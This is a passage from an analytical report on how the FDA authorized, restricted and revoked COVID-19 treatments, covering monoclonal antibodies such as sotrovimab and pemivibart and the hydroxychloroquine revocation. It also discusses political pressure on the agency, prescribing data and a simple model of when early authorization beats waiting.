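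The high threshold also protected patients from a false alarm. By mid-September 2024, KP.3.1.1 had reached about 53% of infections, and the FDA (2024) announced that pemivibart would probably still work against it. If the FDA had applied a 50% limit and trusted the early results, it would have taken away the drug on evidence it later rejected. Under the 90% limit, the EUA would have stayed in force even if KP.3.1.1 and the next two most common variants, which together made up about 76% of infections, had all been resistant.

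The limit does not seem to have been triggered since. The FDA's list of reviews shows no action under it, and Pemgarda was still authorized in September 2026. Its EUA will end with the others in June 2027.

### Pauses, limits and revocations compared

The table shows how much the share of resistant variants differed from one government action to the next. Officials cited these shares at the time, often using data a week or more old.

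| Product | Date | Action | Share of resistant variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab alone | 16 April 2021 | Revocation | About 20% |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | May 2021 | Distribution pause in some states | Above 10% in the state |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | 25 June 2021 | National distribution pause | Above 11% |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | 27 August 2021 | Shipments resume in some states | 5% or less in the state |
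| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab; REGEN-COV | 24 January 2022 | Restriction, all regions | Above 99% |
| Sotrovimab | 25 March 2022 | Restriction, two regions | Above 50% in each region |
| Sotrovimab | 5 April 2022 | Restriction, all regions | Above 50% in each region |
| Bebtelovimab | 30 November 2022 | Restriction, all regions | 57% |
| Evusheld | 26 January 2023 | Restriction, all regions | Above 90% |
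| Pemivibart | 26 August 2024 | Threshold set in advance | Use ends above 90% |

The availability of other drugs justifies some of this variation, but not all of it. The government acted early when doctors had good substitutes, as in spring 2021, and late when they had none, as with Evusheld. The same reasoning would have justified keeping REGEN-COV for part of December 2021, but hardly until Omicron caused 99% of cases, and it would have justified keeping bebtelovimab for longer.

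Officials could pause distribution at a low threshold, and easily resume it, without deciding whether the product still qualified for an EUA. Unlike a pause, a restriction covered doses already in stock, and the FDA could apply it to one region at a time.

Regional restrictions mattered less than one might expect. The FDA extended sotrovimab's restriction to the whole country after 11 days, because BA.2 soon spread in the other regions too. Regional restrictions would have been more useful in December 2021, when alternatives were scarcer and each week of access would have helped patients more in regions where Delta was still dominant.

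The FDA usually revoked an antibody's EUA long after use of the drug had stopped. It left the EUAs in place so that hospitals could keep their stock in case susceptible variants returned, but after January 2022 those variants never returned in sufficient numbers. REGEN-COV's EUA lasted almost three years after the FDA ended all use of the drug.

The early revocation of bamlanivimab is the exception, and it did little harm because hospitals could still use their remaining supply. Lilly could ship them etesevimab by itself, and doctors could give the two drugs together under the EUA for the combination.

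### Was it a mistake to stop sotrovimab?

Most of these restrictions are uncontroversial because the antibodies had lost nearly all their activity. Sotrovimab kept some activity against BA.2, and the FDA had to decide whether that was enough.

FDA reviewers estimated how much sotrovimab would reach the lungs after the authorized 500 mg dose. They compared that with the EC90, the concentration that blocks 90% of infections in the laboratory. GSK's tests on two samples of BA.2 gave EC90s of about 6.8 and 14.8 micrograms per milliliter (µg/mL). Studies of other antibodies suggested that the concentration in the lungs was between 6.5% and 12% of the concentration in the blood. To reach the EC90 in the lungs, a patient would then need the following concentrations in the blood:

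| Share reaching the lungs | Blood level needed, EC90 of 6.8 µg/mL | Blood level needed, EC90 of 14.8 µg/mL |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 105 µg/mL | 228 µg/mL |
| 12% | 57 µg/mL | 123 µg/mL |

Under the least favorable assumptions, the reviewers did not expect the dose to reach the target in 90% of patients. Under more favorable assumptions, they expected most patients to stay above the target for only one to five days, which they thought might be too short.

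GSK used a figure of 25% for the share reaching the lungs, based on a study in monkeys. Scientists who agreed on every laboratory result could still disagree about whether the drug should work, depending on whether they used 25% or 6.5%. If a patient had 100 µg/mL of sotrovimab in the blood, about 100 times the EC50 for BA.2, the lungs would contain 6.5 µg/mL at the lower percentage, which is below both EC90s, or 25 µg/mL at the higher one, which is well above both.

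The reviewers acknowledged that nobody had established how well the method predicted results in patients, that nobody had measured sotrovimab itself in human lungs, and that Omicron seemed to multiply more in the upper airways than earlier variants did. The method also covers only neutralization, although antibodies can recruit other parts of the immune system against infected cells.

The FDA reviewers' second method used an earlier trial, COMET-TAIL, instead of the lung estimate. The trial compared doses of sotrovimab, and its investigators stopped giving a 250 mg injection because more of those patients went to hospital or died than patients on 500 mg. The reviewers took that injection's activity against Delta as a benchmark for a dose that was too weak, and compared it with the 500 mg infusion's activity against BA.2. This ties the laboratory data to patient outcomes, which the lung calculation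 doesn't do. But the trial compared the weaker dose with a stronger one, not with no treatment, so the benchmark can't show that sotrovimab had become useless.

The reviewers concluded that the authorized dose was unlikely to work against BA.2. They also worried that weak treatment might encourage resistant viruses to evolve, and noted that four other drugs should still work fully. A larger dose might have worked, but they did not think they had enough data to recommend one. Vir Biotechnology (2022) said that it and its partner, GSK, were already preparing a case for a higher dose.

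Britain's medicines regulator looked at the same evidence and left sotrovimab's license in place. It told The BMJ in April 2022 that it was studying the FDA's data and reviewing whether the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. In 2023 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to offer, recommended sotrovimab for high-risk patients who could not take Paxlovid. These patients had the most to lose from a withdrawal, though the drug's role was narrower than it had been before BA.2.

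#### What happened to patients

Observational studies offered some support for sotrovimab. Dela Cruz (2025), in *Early sotrovimab use cuts risk of severe outcomes in high-risk COVID-19 patients*, described a large study in which 4.0% of patients treated within ten days of diagnosis went to hospital within 29 days, compared with 4.7% of untreated patients. The difference was highly statistically significant but small. Taken at face value, it means doctors would have to treat about 143 patients to prevent one hospitalization.

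The relative reduction was about 15%. In COMET-ICE, the randomized trial of early treatment run before Omicron, sotrovimab cut hospitalization or death by 79%. An effect as small as 15% could easily come from differences between the patients. People who get an infusion within days of a positive test may be better connected to their doctors, or healthier in ways that the records don't show. The study suggests that sotrovimab did some good in practice, but it doesn't establish whether the drug worked against BA.2.

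RECOVERY, the British trial that had settled the question of hydroxychloroquine, provided much better evidence. Between January 2022 and March 2024, its investigators randomly assigned 1,723 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia at 107 hospitals to usual care with or without sotrovimab. More than 99% of the patients whose virus they could sequence had Omicron.

Across all patients, sotrovimab made no clear difference to mortality. Within 28 days, 177 of 828 patients assigned to it had died (21%), compared with 201 of 895 on usual care (22%). The death rate ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.16).

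The investigators had planned to look first at the patients who seemed most likely to benefit, so their main group was the half with the highest levels of a viral protein, or antigen, in their blood when they joined the trial. In this group, 82 of 355 patients on sotrovimab died (23%), compared with 106 of 365 on usual care (29%), a rate ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.99). If that estimate is right, treating about 17 such patients would save one life.

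The result calls for caution mainly because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). One or two more deaths in the sotrovimab group would have made it non-significant. Among patients with low antigen levels, the death rate was slightly higher on sotrovimab after adjustment for age and breathing support (rate ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.64). The difference between the high- and low-antigen groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

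The investigators chose to divide patients by antigen level only after recruitment had closed, but before they had seen the results by treatment. That timing protects against picking the most flattering subgroup, but the cutoff was the median, and no natural break in the data supported it. Sotrovimab also did not reduce the amount of virus in nose swabs by day three or five, though Abani and colleagues pointed out that this effect usually appears later, from about day seven. They had hoped to recruit around 5,500 patients, but hospital admissions fell and the trial's funding ended.

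Even if the benefit in the high-antigen group was real, it doesn't show that the FDA was wrong. RECOVERY used 1,000 mg of sotrovimab, twice the dose the FDA had judged too weak. Its patients were in hospital, while the American EUA had always excluded patients hospitalized for COVID-19. The main results combined people infected with BA.1, BA.2 and later Omicron variants, so they don't isolate the drug's effect on the variant behind the FDA's decision. The trial also compared sotrovimab with usual care, while the FDA had to compare it with drugs the agency expected to work better.

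The trial does count against the stronger claim that an antibody with such reduced potency in the laboratory can't help patients with Omicron. The antibody probably helped some of them at the higher dose. The FDA was right to stop routine use of 500 mg when doctors could give bebtelovimab or Paxlovid instead. Its case for stopping the antibody was weaker for patients who couldn't take Paxlovid, especially after it also stopped bebtelovimab in November 2022 and left them with fewer options.

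A randomized trial of the higher dose of sotrovimab in high-risk outpatients could have shown how much benefit those patients were losing without it. The best time to run one was 2022, while BA.2 and its close relatives were common. By early 2024, variants with the K356T mutation had become dominant worldwide, and sotrovimab was unlikely to work at either dose.

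## Making a withdrawal take effect

When the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA on 15 June 2020, it closed one legal route to the drug and left others open. Hospitals could no longer start new patients on leftover tablets from the Strategic National Stockpile under the EUA. Hospital patients already taking those tablets could finish their course if their doctors found it necessary. The FDA advised against continuing treatment outside a trial, but the statute guarantees that option.

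After the revocation, companies could still ship approved hydroxychloroquine between states, pharmacies could still sell it, and doctors could still prescribe it off-label for COVID-19. The revocation restricted the donated chloroquine more. That drug was unapproved, so without the EUA nobody could legally ship it across state lines, but the stockpile had apparently never sent any out.

Revocation may also have exposed suppliers to lawsuits. *FDA's Revocation of the Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine EUA* (2020), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, warned that the revocation could test the limits of the PREP Act, which gives suppliers of emergency products legal immunity.

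The government still had 63 million doses of hydroxychloroquine and 2 million doses of chloroquine in its stockpile, according to *US stockpile stuck with 63 million doses of hydroxychloroquine*, a CNN report carried by KVIA. It could stop shipping those, and the health department said it was discussing the options with the companies that had donated them. The 31 million doses of hydroxychloroquine already distributed were harder to deal with because the federal government had not tracked them beyond the states. The FDA referred questions about returns to the department's preparedness office.

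### Whether doctors stopped prescribing hydroxychloroquine

Hospital doctors had mostly stopped prescribing hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine before the revocation. Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, used electronic health records to follow the treatment of 71,366 American patients week by week. In the last week of March 2020, 87% of patients on ventilators and 54% of the others received either drug. By the end of May, fewer than 5% of either group did.

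Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, found much the same among 13,957 patients at 85 hospitals. They excluded anyone who was already taking hydroxychloroquine or had lupus or rheumatoid arthritis. Use fell from 55.2% of patients in March and April to 4.8% in May and June, and then to 0.8% in July and August. A few hospitals kept using it, including one that gave it to 36% of its patients in July and August.

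Bradley and colleagues credited the fall to randomized trials that had found no benefit. The dates only partly support this. The Tang trial appeared in mid-May and RECOVERY's result in June, but use averaged 4.8% across May and June, so it must have been low for most of May. Zalocusky and colleagues thought safety concerns were the likely reason, which fits the dates better because the FDA issued its warning on 24 April. Either way, the revocation can explain at most the last few percentage points of the fall.

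The revocation had no direct legal effect outside hospitals, because the EUA had never covered patients there. *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty* (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many prescriptions retail pharmacies filled, using a database that covers 92% of them. The table shows prescriptions for people who had not taken either drug in the previous 12 months.

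| Month | New prescriptions, 2019 | New prescriptions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 28,741 | 30,476 |
| March | 30,737 | 222,382 |
| April | 31,748 | 106,184 |
| May | 33,140 | 37,537 |
| June | 29,871 | 38,803 |

New prescriptions fell by 83% between March and May and then rose slightly in June, the month of the revocation. Monthly totals can't separate the two halves of June, but they show no sharp drop. Some states had more power over these prescriptions than the FDA. New Jersey's pharmacy board, for example, required a diagnosis and a positive test, and limited patients to a 14-day supply.

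Harvard Gazette's *The politics behind ineffective COVID treatments* (2022) reports that doctors still prescribed roughly twice as much hydroxychloroquine from June to December 2020 as in the same months of 2019. The finding comes from a study by Michael Barnett and colleagues, who examined insurance claims from about 18.5 million adults. After June, doctors prescribed significantly more of the drug in the most Republican counties than in the least Republican ones, a gap that had not existed in 2019. There was no such gap for two similar drugs that nobody had promoted for COVID-19. The timing doesn't prove that the revocation caused the split, and county data can't show how individual patients or doctors voted. But the pattern indicates that the FDA's decision did not persuade doctors everywhere.

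Better drugs may have done more than the revocation to end off-label use. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine prescriptions during the COVID-19 pandemic soared far above pre-pandemic levels* reports on claims from 8.1 million patients. Outpatient use of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, an antiparasitic that people also took for COVID-19, fell 93% between March 2022 and June 2023, once Paxlovid and other authorized drugs were available. The figure combines the two drugs, and some of the drop must be because fewer people sought treatment after the first Omicron wave.

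### Control over antibody supply

The government had much more control over antibodies. They were unapproved, so doctors could not prescribe them off-label, and federal officials decided how many doses each state received.

Florida's complaints show how much federal control of the supply mattered. In December 2021 the government paused shipments of REGEN-COV and the Lilly combination until it had more data on Omicron (Khandekar and Shibu, 2022, *U.S. FDA limits use of Regeneron, Lilly COVID-19 antibody treatments*). It lifted the pause after Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, objected, according to the Florida Governor's Office (2022). On 3 January Governor Ron DeSantis demanded at least 30,000 more doses a week. He said the state had more than $800 million to spend on antibody treatment, but it still depended on the federal allocation for doses.

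The government gave up the pause and shipped enough of the two treatments for more than 300,000 patients between early January and the FDA's restriction on 24 January, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *'We're going to fight'*. Officials could have used federal control of supply to stop most of these shipments, but chose not to.

The restriction took effect quickly at Florida's state-run sites. The state announced that evening that all of them would close (Florida Department of Health, *Monoclonal Antibody Sites Statewide Will Be Closed After FDA Removes Treatment Authorization*, 2022). But many hospitals kept giving the two treatments. Anderson, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Administration of Anti–SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies After US Food and Drug Administration Deauthorization*, added up the weekly reports that hospitals had to send to the health department. Hospitals reported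 giving 158,395 doses between the restriction and the end of June 2022. At the lowest Medicare payment of $450 per dose, these cost about $71 million.

Florida accounted for 24% of these doses and New York for 20%, so DeSantis's opposition can't be the whole explanation. Eleven states used more than half of their remaining stock, while 14 used less than a tenth. Anderson and colleagues suggested that some hospitals didn't know about the restriction, or misread it because the EUAs were still in place. They had only state totals, so they couldn't tell whether few or many hospitals were responsible. The count also depends on hospitals reporting the right product, and it leaves out prisons and federal health systems. Even if the count is far too high, tens of thousands of patients received an infusion that almost certainly did nothing for them.

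### Florida's objections

DeSantis demanded that the federal government reverse the restriction. The Florida Governor's Office (2022) quoted him as saying the government had acted "without a shred of clinical data" and had forced doctors to choose between treating patients and breaking the law. According to ABC Action News (2022), he also argued that the treatments would be worth giving even if they were only half as effective against Omicron, and that doctors couldn't tell whether a patient had Omicron or Delta.

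The FDA had relied on laboratory tests, not on a trial in Omicron patients, but the loss of potency was enormous. Greenberg and Settles (2022) reported in *DeSantis doesn't tell full story about evidence for FDA move* that it was more than 1,000-fold for REGEN-COV and nearly 3,000-fold for the Lilly combination, and that both manufacturers acknowledged the problem. Nothing suggested that these treatments were still worth keeping, though a treatment that was half as effective might well have been.

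The point about Delta was weak by late January, especially in Florida. *The clinical effectiveness of REGEN-COV in SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that Omicron made up more than 90% of samples in the University of Miami's health system by the second week of December, about six weeks before the FDA acted.

The FDA said the restriction spared patients side effects, including potentially serious allergic reactions, from drugs it did not expect to help them. Such reactions were uncommon, so this benefit was modest, but it was enough to justify the restriction because continuing to give the drugs had almost no expected benefit.

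DeSantis's complaint about the lack of warning was more justified. The restriction led to more than 2,000 cancelled appointments in Florida, according to the Florida Governor's Office (2022), and patients had to look for other treatments when sotrovimab was scarce. The December pause and the NIH's warning had given clinics some idea that a restriction was coming, but not when. The FDA could have told states a few days ahead, or announced in December at what share of Omicron cases it would end the drugs' use. It did something similar for sotrovimab a month later.

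### Attempts to bring hydroxychloroquine back

The Henry Ford Health System in Detroit asked the FDA for a new hydroxychloroquine EUA on 6 July 2020, three weeks after the agency revoked the first one. Henry Ford had already published an observational study that found lower death rates among treated patients. On 7 July, President Trump publicly called for a second EUA, according to BioCentury's *FDA credibility on the line with White House pressure on hydroxychloroquine* (2020).

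The request had come partly from the White House. Emails published by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis show that Steven Hatfill, a volunteer White House adviser, drafted it at the direction of Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser. Hatfill then chose Henry Ford to submit it and told a doctor there never to mention the White House together with his name. He also organized a petition to keep pressure on the FDA, and counted at least 8,000 signatures. Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later told the subcommittee that Navarro had inappropriately pressured him to reissue the EUA.

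The FDA denied the request on 10 August. Eight days later, Republican senators Ron Johnson, Mike Lee and Ted Cruz sent a letter asking it to explain both the denial and the original revocation (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Johnson, Lee, Cruz Call for Explanation into FDA's Emergency Use Authorization Decisions*, 2020). Johnson also lobbied Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff. He reported that Meadows would ask Azar, the health secretary, to issue whatever approval the department could, but said that nobody in the administration apart from Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to be involved with the drug.

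The FDA stood by the revocation, but its position was less secure than it looked. Azar could probably have tried to take back the delegated power to issue EUAs, and the low "may be effective" standard would have made a new EUA easier to defend than a full approval. The revocation lasted partly because he and other senior officials didn't want to reopen the question.

### Whether the reversal damaged trust

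Hahn worried that the pressure to reauthorize hydroxychloroquine would undermine confidence in vaccines and other treatments, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Such an effect is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how the reversal affected the public.

The most relevant survey is *Misinformation, Trust, and Use of Ivermectin and Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19* (Perlis, Lunz Trujillo and colleagues, 2023). The survey covered 13,438 American adults who had had COVID-19, or thought they had, and 3.9% reported taking hydroxychloroquine. People who trusted scientists had about 37% lower odds of having taken hydroxychloroquine or ivermectin, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and political party. People who believed false claims about vaccines had higher odds. However, people who had taken one of the two drugs were more likely than others to trust drug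 companies (62% versus 49%), so they were not simply suspicious of all medicine.

Perlis and colleagues ran the survey in the winter of 2022–23, more than two years after the revocation, and did not ask about it. Distrust may have led people to the drugs, or the fight over the drugs may have made them distrustful. In *Charting the Information and Misinformation Landscape to Characterize Misinfodemics on Social Media*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) analyzed 12.7 million tweets that linked to unreliable websites and found that hydroxychloroquine and government agencies were two of the three main themes. This shows what people were arguing about, but it also leaves the cause uncertain, since the FDA's reversal may not have started the argument.

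A survey that asked the same people the same questions before and after 15 June 2020 would have been more useful. Even so, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the revocation from the effects of other events that year. In August, for example, Hahn badly overstated the benefits of convalescent plasma at a White House press conference and had to apologize. People could have lost trust in the FDA because it authorized hydroxychloroquine, because it revoked the authorization, or because they saw politicians pressuring the agency. Each would call for a different remedy.

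### What a working withdrawal needs

The hydroxychloroquine and antibody withdrawals suggest four practical requirements:

- **Control of supply.** Officials must be able to stop new shipments and know where the delivered stock is. If hospitals are to keep that stock for possible later use, someone should check that they are not using it in the meantime.
- **A substitute.** Patients need another treatment that they can actually get on the day of the withdrawal. An authorized drug that is out of stock doesn't count.
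- **Notice to prescribers.** Doctors should know in advance what evidence would end a product's use. When it does end, they need a message that gives the date, the rule for stored doses and the alternatives.
- **A rule for people already using the product.** The statute protects patients who have already started treatment. It does nothing for people with an appointment the next morning, who need someone to call them and arrange another treatment.

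## Judging whether early authorization with fast revocation worked

We should judge the FDA by whether patients did better than they would have if it had waited, rather than by how many authorizations it revoked. According to *The evidence base for emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 treatments* (2023), eight COVID-19 treatments had received EUAs by the end of May 2021, and the FDA had revoked two of them, hydroxychloroquine and bamlanivimab, by the end of September. A regulator could avoid revocations entirely by authorizing nothing until the evidence was complete, but its patients might be worse off.

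### When authorizing early beats waiting

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. It is an original simplification and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a trial of a promising drug is under way, and a regulator must either authorize the drug now or wait for the result. Authorizing now is better when:

p·b·T > (1 − p)·h·(T + L) + D

- p is the chance that the drug works.
- b is the daily benefit if it works, and h is the daily harm if it doesn't, with the same number of patients taking it each day.
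- T is the time to evidence, the days from authorization until evidence good enough to settle the question exists.
- L is the time to action, the days from that evidence until the regulator withdraws or narrows the authorization.
- D is the cost of any delay that the authorization causes to trials.

If the drug works, patients get it T days sooner than they would have by waiting. If it doesn't, it harms patients for T days before anyone knows, and for another L days while the regulator acts. In this model, a regulator who waited would authorize a proven drug immediately. In practice, authorization takes time too, so the case for authorizing early is slightly stronger than in the model.

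Suppose a drug has a 25% chance of working. It would save four lives a day if it works and cause one death a day if it doesn't. The trial takes 100 days, and revocation takes another 20.

Expected gain: 0.25 × 4 × 100 = 100 lives

Expected loss: 0.75 × 1 × 120 = 90 lives

Authorizing early saves 10 more lives than waiting if it doesn't delay any trials. Revoking on the day of the result would raise the margin to 25. But if the authorization draws patients away from the trial and delays the result by 30 days, the expected loss grows by 0.75 × 1 × 30 = 22.5 lives, and waiting becomes the better choice. A day's delay in the trial does as much harm as a day's delay at the regulator, and trials can easily be delayed by months. The total harm would be greater still, because patients in other countries are waiting for the same result.

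The legal test for an EUA asks about benefits and risks to patients. It doesn't require the FDA to consider D.

### Hydroxychloroquine: little to gain from a faster revocation

For hydroxychloroquine, T was 69 days, from the EUA to the RECOVERY result, and L was 10 days. The other values are guesses. RECOVERY's investigators wanted the trial to detect a drug that cut deaths by a fifth. About 25% of their usual-care patients died, so such a drug would have saved five lives per 100 patients. In the final results, two more patients per 100 died with hydroxychloroquine than without it, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial used a higher dose than the one in the EUA. The table therefore uses three levels of harm. For each, it shows the probability of the drug working at which early authorization would break even, leaving out any delay to trials.

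| Deaths caused per 100 patients if the drug fails | Break-even chance, revocation after 10 days | Break-even chance, revocation the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% |

Cassidy and colleagues cite estimates that 9.6% to 13.8% of drug candidates eventually win FDA approval. These figures are only a crude guide to hydroxychloroquine's chances in March 2020. Doctors already knew the drug's main risks, which improved its chances, but few approved drugs cut deaths by a fifth. If the chance was about 10%, authorizing the drug was a bad bet at the highest level of harm, an even bet at the middle level and a good bet at the lowest. A modest delay to trials would be enough to make the middle case a bad bet.

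Revoking the EUA on the same day would barely have changed any of this. If use had been constant, the last 10 of the 79 days would account for 13% of patients' exposure to the drug. But in hospital records, the share of non-ventilated patients who received hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine fell from 54% in the last week of March to under 5% by the end of May. The last column below assumes that use fell in a straight line between those points and then stayed at 5%, and that the number of patients in hospital stayed the same throughout.

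| Evidence that might have justified revocation | Days from then to revocation | Share of exposure remaining, constant use | Share remaining, falling use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA safety warning, 24 April | 52 | 66% | 39% |
| FDA dosing review, 15 May | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| RECOVERY result, 5 June | 10 | 13% | 3% |

So if RECOVERY was the only evidence good enough to justify revocation, the fastest possible revocation would have prevented about 3% of the exposure. Even a revocation on the day of the first safety warning would have come after most of the exposure. These figures also include off-label use, which the FDA could not have ended by revoking the EUA.

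A faster trial would have helped more than a faster regulator, but even with instant enrollment, RECOVERY would have needed about four weeks because it measured deaths within 28 days. The larger waste was in other trials. In January 2022, *A review of clinical efficacy data supporting emergency use authorization for COVID-19* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found 325 registered trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, of which 23 had reported results and two were positive. The FDA has since acknowledged that investigators launched COVID-19 trials quickly but that few were large enough to guide decisions.

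### Antibodies: good early bets, slower withdrawals

Most of the antibodies had passed randomized trials before the FDA authorized them, so p was high from the start. The model has to start counting time again when a new variant appears, because that is when doubt about the product begins.

Laboratory evidence on Omicron came quickly because a neutralization test doesn't require waiting for patients to recover or die. The World Health Organization named the variant on 26 November 2021, and Yoo and colleagues cite a laboratory paper on its resistance to antibodies dated 7 December. The FDA restricted REGEN-COV and the Lilly combination on 24 January 2022. The evidence therefore took about 11 days to arrive (T), and the restriction took about 48 more (L). Roughly 80% of the total interval came after the first good evidence, compared with 13% for hydroxychloroquine.

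The avoidable delay was shorter than 48 days, since many patients still had Delta infections in December. But officials had already found a reasonable compromise in late December, when they paused the Lilly combination only where Omicron exceeded 80% of infections. They soon lifted that pause.

Early authorization was worth much more for the antibodies than for hydroxychloroquine, because the antibodies were useful for only a short time. Cassidy and colleagues write that the FDA has six to ten months to decide on an ordinary application. Sotrovimab was in use for 314 days before the FDA ended its use nationwide, and bebtelovimab for 292. An ordinary review could have taken up most of that time, and the FDA might have approved each drug just as it stopped working.

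Trial results and usage figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. In the trials of the Lilly combination, 2.1% of treated patients went to hospital, compared with 7.0% on placebo, so treating about 20 patients prevented one hospitalization. According to the FDA, 1.2 million of the 2.52 million antibody courses distributed were reported as used. If every course used had worked as well as the Lilly combination did in the trials, the antibodies would have prevented about 59,000 hospitalizations. The real number must be lower, because some patients took them for prevention, some were vaccinated and at lower risk, and some had resistant variants. If it were only a quarter as high, the antibodies would still have prevented about 15,000 hospitalizations.

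### What research on conditional approval recommends

Before the pandemic, health economists had distinguished two ways of handling a promising but uncertain treatment (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016, *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies With, Without, or Only in Research*). "Approval with research" makes the treatment available to everyone while studies continue, whereas "only in research" limits it to patients who join a suitable study.

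They wrote for health systems deciding what to pay for, so their calculation includes money and the care it could have bought for other patients. Their reasoning applies fairly well to an emergency authorization. A decision-maker first asks whether the treatment is likely to do more good than harm overall, then whether more research is worthwhile and could still happen after approval. If approval would prevent the research, they have to weigh the benefit to current patients against the loss to future ones, which is roughly what D stands for in the model.

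If a treatment isn't expected to do net good, Claxton and colleagues would normally restrict it to research or reject it. They would approve it for wide use only if the research were impossible without approval and valuable enough to justify the losses from that use. Randomized trials are generally possible without approval, as RECOVERY showed for hydroxychloroquine. Claxton and colleagues add that even a free treatment may belong only in research if its effectiveness or harms are very uncertain. Uncertainty about hydroxychloroquine was therefore a reason to hold back, even though manufacturers had donated the stockpile's supply.

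By this reasoning, Britain's rule that patients could take the drug only in trials was the better choice in March 2020, unless one thought the drug very likely to work.

Claxton and colleagues also stress costs that nobody can recover if the decision later changes. With a slow disease, patients can often postpone treatment until the evidence is better. A patient in hospital with COVID-19 could not wait ten weeks for a trial, so withholding a drug that worked would have denied that patient the chance to benefit. But revocation can't undo treatment already given. Urgency therefore makes a wrong decision more serious whether the drug is authorized or withheld, and doesn't by itself favor early access.

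*A framework for coverage decisions* similarly recommends that decision-makers consider how coverage would affect further research and what it would cost to reverse the decision.

#### Adaptive licensing

Eichler, Baird and colleagues were more optimistic about early access in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (2015). Under adaptive licensing, a regulator first approves a drug for a small group of patients, then widens or narrows the approval at planned intervals as evidence arrives. The European Medicines Agency later ran a pilot called Adaptive Pathways, according to *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*.

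This resembles early authorization with fast revocation but has stricter conditions. The regulator and the company agree in advance on what evidence to collect and by when. Together with those who pay for the drug, they tightly control who uses it. Officials must also have the power and the "political willingness" to restrict or withdraw it. Eichler and colleagues argue that with these precautions, patients would face less actual risk than under ordinary licensing, even though there is less evidence at the start.

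The hydroxychloroquine EUA had little of this. It covered a broad group of hospital patients, required only a survey with no comparison group, and did not restrict off-label prescribing. The pemivibart EUA, which had a published limit on resistant variants, came closer.

Eichler and colleagues usually see no reason to treat fast diseases as more urgent than slow ones, since each year without a drug means one year's worth of patients miss out on it either way. They make an exception for pandemics, where urgency depends on how soon infections will peak. The model's assumption of constant use is therefore unrealistic, and the first weeks of an authorization can matter far more than the last.

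The most recent retrospective study, *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* (Katayama and Shikano, 2025), also recommends authorizing a drug promptly for a limited group, then expanding as data accumulate. It examined 14 products that received EUAs, of which 13 had been tested in placebo-controlled trials and the other was a sedative. The study left out hydroxychloroquine, so it shows how quickly companies could produce good evidence but is little help in judging authorizations made without it.

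Since 2005, Medicare, the U.S. federal insurance program for older people, has covered some new treatments only for patients who take part in clinical studies, according to *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*. The government could similarly have sent hydroxychloroquine from its stockpile only to hospitals that agreed to test it in randomized trials. Doctors could still have prescribed the drug off-label, but the government would at least have used its own supply to find out whether it worked.

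### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first four treatment EUAs in November 2020. *COVID-19 Vaccine and Therapeutic Efforts* concluded that the FDA had not consistently published the evidence behind its decisions. The fact sheets for remdesivir and bamlanivimab described the trials in detail, while those for hydroxychloroquine did not mention the evidence. The FDA gave a fuller account only in the memorandum attached to the revocation.

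This probably did practical harm. The FDA's dosing mistake came from a published paper that any pharmacologist could check. If the agency had explained in March how it chose the dose, an outsider might have found the mistake weeks earlier.

GAO also found that the FDA authorized drugs most broadly where its evidence was weakest. It first authorized remdesivir, which had a randomized trial, only for patients with severe disease. It authorized hydroxychloroquine for any hospitalized patient who could not join a trial, although the original letter cited no clinical trial data. Under adaptive licensing, the drug with weaker evidence would have had the narrower authorization.

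The audit's findings on the unintended effects of EUAs are less solid, partly because some rest on informed opinion rather than measurement. An FDA official and two outside groups told GAO that an EUA can make it harder to enroll patients in trials, and three groups said the public seems to treat an authorized drug as the recommended one. GAO also linked the hydroxychloroquine EUA to drug shortages, but off-label prescribing had caused shortages before the FDA acted.

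In a 2020 audit, GAO recommended that the FDA find ways to publish its scientific reviews consistently, and seek new legal authority if necessary. Rubin's *JAMA* news item, *More Transparency Needed for COVID-19 Emergency Authorizations* (2020), presented this as a way to improve public trust. The FDA announced on the day of the audit that it would post its reviews (BioCentury, *FDA to post data on COVID-19 therapeutic, vaccine EUAs*, 2020), and it now posts them with confidential details removed. In a later audit, GAO asked the agency for a policy on unauthorized COVID-19 tests, which the FDA had begun phasing out in November 2021. GAO did not judge in either audit whether the FDA should have authorized hydroxychloroquine.

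### The case that the system corrected itself

On 23 April 2020, FDA commissioner Hahn promised to revoke the authorization for hydroxychloroquine if trials showed it was not safe and effective. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* quotes him as saying the FDA "would absolutely use those data and we would rescind the EUA". The agency did so ten days after the first large trial result, against the president's wishes. An FDA presentation, PQRI's *Emergency Use Authorizations* (2021), used the hydroxychloroquine and bamlanivimab revocations as its examples of how the process works.

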